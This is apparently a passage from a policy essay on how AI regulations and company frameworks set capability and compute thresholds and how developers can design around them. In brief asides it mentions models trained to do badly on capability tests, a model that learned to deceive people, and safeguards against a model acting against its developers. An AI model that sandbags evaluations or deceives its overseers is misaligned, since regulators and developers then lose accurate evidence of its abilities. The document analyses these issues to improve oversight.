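Suppose progress was once ninefold a year but has become harder, so that human researchers alone would now achieve only threefold, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold.

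| Wording | Compared with | Gain needed in a year | Met at ninefold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Threefold, the rate expected without AI | 3 × 3 = ninefold | Yes |
| July 2026 | Also ninefold, the fastest earlier rate | 9 × 9 = 81-fold | No |

Anthropic explained that it had in mind cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Progress may then continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of AI rapidly improving itself. The argument is sound for that purpose, but the July wording also leaves a company below the threshold when half of its progress already depends on AI.

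METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

On 9 November, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz rejected that conclusion. The next day, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner argues that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about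 the direction of the company's research. The policy allows Anthropic to base a finding on what it expects as well as what it observes. But someone who read only the system card would have got a very different impression.

This threshold also determines when outsiders must check the company's work. Anthropic has to commission an external review only if a model crosses the threshold for AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version of its risk report. A finding that no model has crossed therefore also removes the obligation to have anyone else examine the evidence. (The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can ask for a review at any time, and METR carried out its review before the company declared the threshold met.)

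In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

### Weak tests and missing knowledge

A model may also score below a threshold because the test did not bring out its full abilities. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had left basic techniques out of some of its tests, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought this was unlikely to have seriously understated a model's abilities.

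The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspect a similar problem in one automated test of RNA sequence design. The model could use one million tokens, worth $50, and the reviewers estimate that the human participants received two to ten times as many resources. Models often do better on hard tasks with more inference compute, so a larger allowance might have raised the score, but the reviewers could not tell from the published information whether it would have.

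Neither case shows that a company weakened a test to get a lower result. The fear that one might is still reasonable, because a company could do it simply by putting little effort into the test, and an outsider would see only the low score.

Developers could instead remove dangerous knowledge from the model, for example by leaving certain scientific papers out of its training data. If the model then could not help an attacker, this would be like redesigning a weapon to do less harm. But if it failed the test questions and could still work with papers that a user supplied, much of the danger would remain despite the lower score. No company appears to have said that it brought a model below a capability threshold this way, and neither Anthropic decision depended on it.

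Vague wording gives companies another way to stay below a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the High level for cybersecurity depends too much on whether a model can automate attacks. A model might make human attackers far more effective before it could replace them, and a company reading the text narrowly could rate such a model below High.

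### When the law makes a framework binding

Company frameworks began as voluntary promises, and GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. In California, and from January 2027 in New York, large frontier developers must follow the frameworks they publish. Under California's SB 53, a company may rewrite its thresholds, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

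Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI promise to adopt a safety framework and put it into effect, but the AI Act does not directly require companies to follow their own frameworks.

It is not always clear which document the law makes binding. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaching the better-known policy therefore does not automatically violate California law, but it could still cause legal trouble if the company had made misleading statements about what it was doing.

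The best-known enforcement dispute so far concerns the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required to stop it from acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case, so it remains unsettled whether a company may rely on its own reading of an ambiguous commitment.

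## Drafting methods that make designing under a threshold less rewarding

Anyone who drafts a restriction has to decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to officials or judges, and companies can take advantage of either choice. Nvidia could design the A800 to fall just below the American export limits because they were exact, and vague wording in OpenAI's framework allowed the company to dispute what it required.

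### Precise rules and general standards

Legal scholars call the two options rules and standards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes them by when the law's content is decided. A rule might list the chemicals that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid releasing hazardous chemicals and leave a court to decide afterwards which ones are hazardous.

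A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody has to study the chemicals first, but it costs less to apply. A company can also check the list before it acts, so it is less likely to break the law by mistake or to give up something harmless out of caution. Kaplow concludes that rules suit conduct that happens often. Suppose a rule costs $3 million more to write than a standard and saves $100,000 each time someone applies it to a product. The rule recovers its extra cost after 30 products. If new technology makes it obsolete within a year, it has to cover those 30 products in that year.

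By this reasoning, standards should suit cluster munitions and the most advanced AI models, because there are few of either. But someone must have the authority to apply a standard. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has no court of its own, so more than 100 governments would each judge their own weapons. AI developers also commit large sums before they start training, so knowing in advance what the law requires is especially valuable to them.

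Kaplow adds that precise wording can help people evade the law, notably in taxation, and that some uncertainty may then be useful. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on rules that fail to achieve their purpose, gives an example from arms control. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never technically in orbit. It could still approach the United States while avoiding the American early-warning system. The two governments did not agree on wording that covered such missiles until 1979.

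A purpose clause, like the one in the cluster munition ban, is a compromise between a rule and a standard. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests going further and instructing courts to read every provision in light of the law's purpose, although it concedes there is little evidence on how well this works. Without such an instruction, a court may follow the text even when the result defeats the law. A 1992 American law required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, but its definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. Record companies later sued the maker of an early MP3 player that copied music only from hard drives. An appeals court ruled that the law therefore did not cover the player, though it accepted that this ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

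### Several measures and smaller steps

Drafters can keep a rule precise but have it measure more than one thing. This makes avoidance harder only if a product must stay below every threshold to avoid the rule, and if its maker cannot lower one measure without giving up something useful. The 2022 export limits did not meet the first condition, because a chip could avoid them by staying below either of two limits. The Convention's cumulative criteria do meet it, because a munition that fails any one of them remains banned.

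*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposals to combine training compute with a model's test scores, its cost in money or energy, or how widely society depends on it. Suppose a law covered any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train or scored above 70 percent on a test of scientific skill. A developer could get below the first threshold by moving compute from training to inference, but the model would probably keep its score and still be covered. To avoid the law, the developer would have to make the model worse at science or train it to do badly on the test. Making it worse at science would reduce the danger, and training it to do badly on the test would be deliberate deception, which is easier to punish than a choice of model size.

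One drawback of adding test scores as a second criterion is that developers can estimate compute before training but learn test scores only afterwards. The second criterion also brings more models under the law, including harmless ones, and officials have to check more measurements.

Lawmakers can also spread the duties over several thresholds, so that a developer saves less by staying just below any one of them. If all the duties begin at 10^25 operations and cost €4 million, a developer planning a slightly larger model saves €4 million by trimming it. If a quarter of the cost begins at each of four thresholds, the same cut saves only €1 million. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes proposals of this kind, including an American bill that would require developers of smaller models to register them and developers of larger ones to obtain a permit. The drawback is more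 paperwork for smaller developers, who would otherwise have no duties.

### Letting officials cover products below the threshold

The European Commission can designate models below 10^25 operations, which adds a case-by-case standard to the fixed threshold. This power reduces the reward for stopping just short of the threshold but does not eliminate that reward. If the duties cost €2 million and a developer sees a 40 percent chance of designation, stopping short saves €1.2 million on average instead of €2 million.

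The same uncertainty affects developers whose models are small for reasons other than avoiding the threshold. Officials can reduce it by publishing the factors they will consider. Kaplow points out that a standard works almost like a rule if everyone knows which study the decision-maker will rely on. But the more exactly officials explain their reasoning, the easier it is to design a model around it, and each decision they publish has a similar effect.

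Discretion without published criteria is harder on companies. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a set of proposals from an American advocacy group, complains that the Trump administration has regularly prevented the release of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, developers could not design models to narrowly avoid the criteria, but they could not design them to comply either.

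### Thresholds that move with the largest models

A threshold can also depend on what other developers have built. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one, and forecasts how many models this would cover compared with a fixed threshold.

The forecast starts with an estimate of the total computing that companies will use for AI. It combines two estimates of annual growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, giving the lower one three times the weight, to get about 4.1-fold. It assumes that training released models will take 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. It then divides that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within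 a factor of ten of the largest. The researchers ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median results and, for 2028, the range that contained 90 percent of the runs.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations, running total | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 operations, running total | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
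| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

The counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while the count for the moving threshold includes only each year's new models. Subtracting one year's median total from the next makes them roughly comparable. On that basis, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 operations in 2028 and 34 would pass 10^26, while the moving threshold would cover 15.

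When the researchers applied their method to 2020–2023, its ranges contained every actual count. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The data also omit many less prominent models, so the totals for 10^25 are probably too low. Epoch AI's separate forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is close to the 24 in the table, although both rely on Epoch AI's data.

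A moving threshold would give regulators a steady workload, but it would do less to discourage avoidance. Developers cannot know exactly where the threshold will be in six months, but they can expect it to rise. If the largest model took 10^27 operations to train, the threshold would be a tenth of that, 10^26. With training compute growing fourfold a year, the threshold would double in six months, so the developer of a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations could avoid regulation by delaying its release. The drafters could prevent this by applying the threshold in force when training began. Officials would also need to know the compute of the largest model, which its developer may not publish, and one exceptionally large model could exempt many others.

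The more basic objection is that a model does not become safer when someone else trains a larger one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes an alternative called effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. At the rate of algorithmic progress given earlier, this adjustment would have lowered a threshold of 10^25 operations in late 2023 to about 6 × 10^23 by late 2026, roughly a thousandth of what it would have been had it kept pace with the largest models. But there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute.

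### Triggers based on the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. Its sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and the paper suggests that legislators could count spending on compute alone.

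A company above that limit could not escape the law by distilling a large model into a small one, moving compute to inference or running hundreds of small models together. The law would not need to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company would report regularly on everything it was training or using. The law could also cover dangers that do not come from a particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

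Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making duties depend directly on dangerous abilities, because a developer would then have a reason not to look for them. A spending limit avoids this problem, since a company's test results do not affect whether the law covers it.

A company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies develop the most advanced models. Their reply is convincing for companies that spend many times the limit, but a company that spends about $1 billion could more easily describe some of its research as ordinary product development.

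The more serious objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model. DeepSeek's reported cost for training V3 was less than one percent of the proposed limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the most advanced, but reply that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules. If only a manageable number of smaller companies could build the dangerous models, a second set of company-based rules might cover them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who may own or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the remaining risk.

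Their reply is a good reason to regulate large developers, but not to exempt small ones. A law could cover a company that exceeds either a spending or a compute threshold. The heavier duties would then apply to the start-up in the earlier example, which avoids them in California and New York because it has no revenue.

### Duties tied to inference or deployment

Duties can also begin when someone uses a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes monitoring inference compute along with other resources that make models more capable. Regulators could track large training runs because these needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, but tracking them becomes less informative as developers find other ways to improve their models.

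*Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models, and finds that companies already sell or use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. One would have cloud companies check the identity of customers who run models, as others have proposed for customers who train them. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven and agreed on five. The ratings describe whether the technology exists, not whether it would stop a determined opponent. None of the twenty was adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that ran the model itself.

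A limit on inference compute would create a new threshold to design around. A customer could divide a large task among many false accounts, or download a model and run it privately. Monitoring inference also intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training does, because it can reveal what individual people ask.

Other proposals would regulate what people use AI for, whatever the model's size, so a hospital could not escape the rule by choosing a model trained with less compute. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, object that compute thresholds miss small models in sensitive settings. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators focus on uses and their effects, and rely on technical proxies sparingly.

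Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on developers. They cite a Texas bill from 2025 that would have required companies to assess the effects of AI on important decisions, such as hiring. Read literally, the bill might have applied to a business that advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also have difficulty detecting some dangers, such as a model that learned during training to deceive people. Rules on use are therefore better suited to harms that depend on the setting than to dangerous abilities in the model itself.

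### Registering large computing clusters

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends pairing rules on models with a requirement to register computing clusters above a threshold for processing speed, memory or both. Registration would let officials check what developers report about their training compute.

The American executive order of 2023 required owners to report clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need less than 12 days to reach the order's general threshold for models, 10^26 operations. But a cluster half that size, working at 40 percent efficiency, could reach it in about two months without passing the threshold for clusters. Drafters who want registration to reveal every large training run therefore have to set the limit for clusters much lower. Many more owners would then have to register,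 including some who never train large models.

### How quickly drafters can correct a threshold

Makers may find a gap that drafters did not foresee, whichever method the drafters choose. A gap is worth less to a maker if officials can close it before the maker recovers the cost of a new design.

| Restriction | How it changes | Main limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Two-thirds of the states voting at an amendment conference must agree | A majority of states parties must then accept the amendment, which binds only those that do |
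| EU compute threshold | The Commission adopts a delegated act | Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and can extend this by another three |
| American export limits | The Bureau of Industry and Security issues a rule or writes to the company | Officials can make a change take effect immediately |

A majority of states parties must agree before an amendment conference can take place. States can also discuss whether the definition still works at the Convention's review conferences, normally held at least five years apart, but they can change it only through the amendment procedure. Even if an amendment succeeded, a state could keep a newly banned weapon by declining to accept the amendment. A slow procedure gives makers and armed forces confidence that a legal weapon will stay legal, and it protects the ban from governments that might want to loosen it.

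In the EU, a delegated act could change the threshold within months. The delay so far has come from deciding whether to raise it, not from the procedure.

American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then publish the final version 30 days before it takes effect. They can sometimes issue an interim final rule instead, which takes effect before they invite comments. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that in October 2023 the Bureau cut off sales of the A800 and H800 to China less than a week after announcing its revised limits. By then, Nvidia had been selling the A800 for about eleven months. The article also says that courts may strike down changes if agencies use such shortcuts too ambitiously.

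Frequent changes do not help if the rule measures the wrong thing. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By the late 1990s, buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work, but the government kept using the same measure until 2006.

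Regular reviews might have exposed that problem sooner. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which every American agency reported that periodic reviews had improved its rules at least sometimes. The agencies were judging their own work, however. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also warns that many agencies treat reviews as a formality. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulators should design oversight to detect when its measurements stop working, instead of replacing each one after it fails.

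For compute thresholds, that would require information about models above and below the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold to catch avoidance. The EU could, for instance, require developers to report the training compute of every general-purpose model above 3 × 10^24 operations, without adding any other duties. Officials could then run the bunching test on reported figures instead of estimates.
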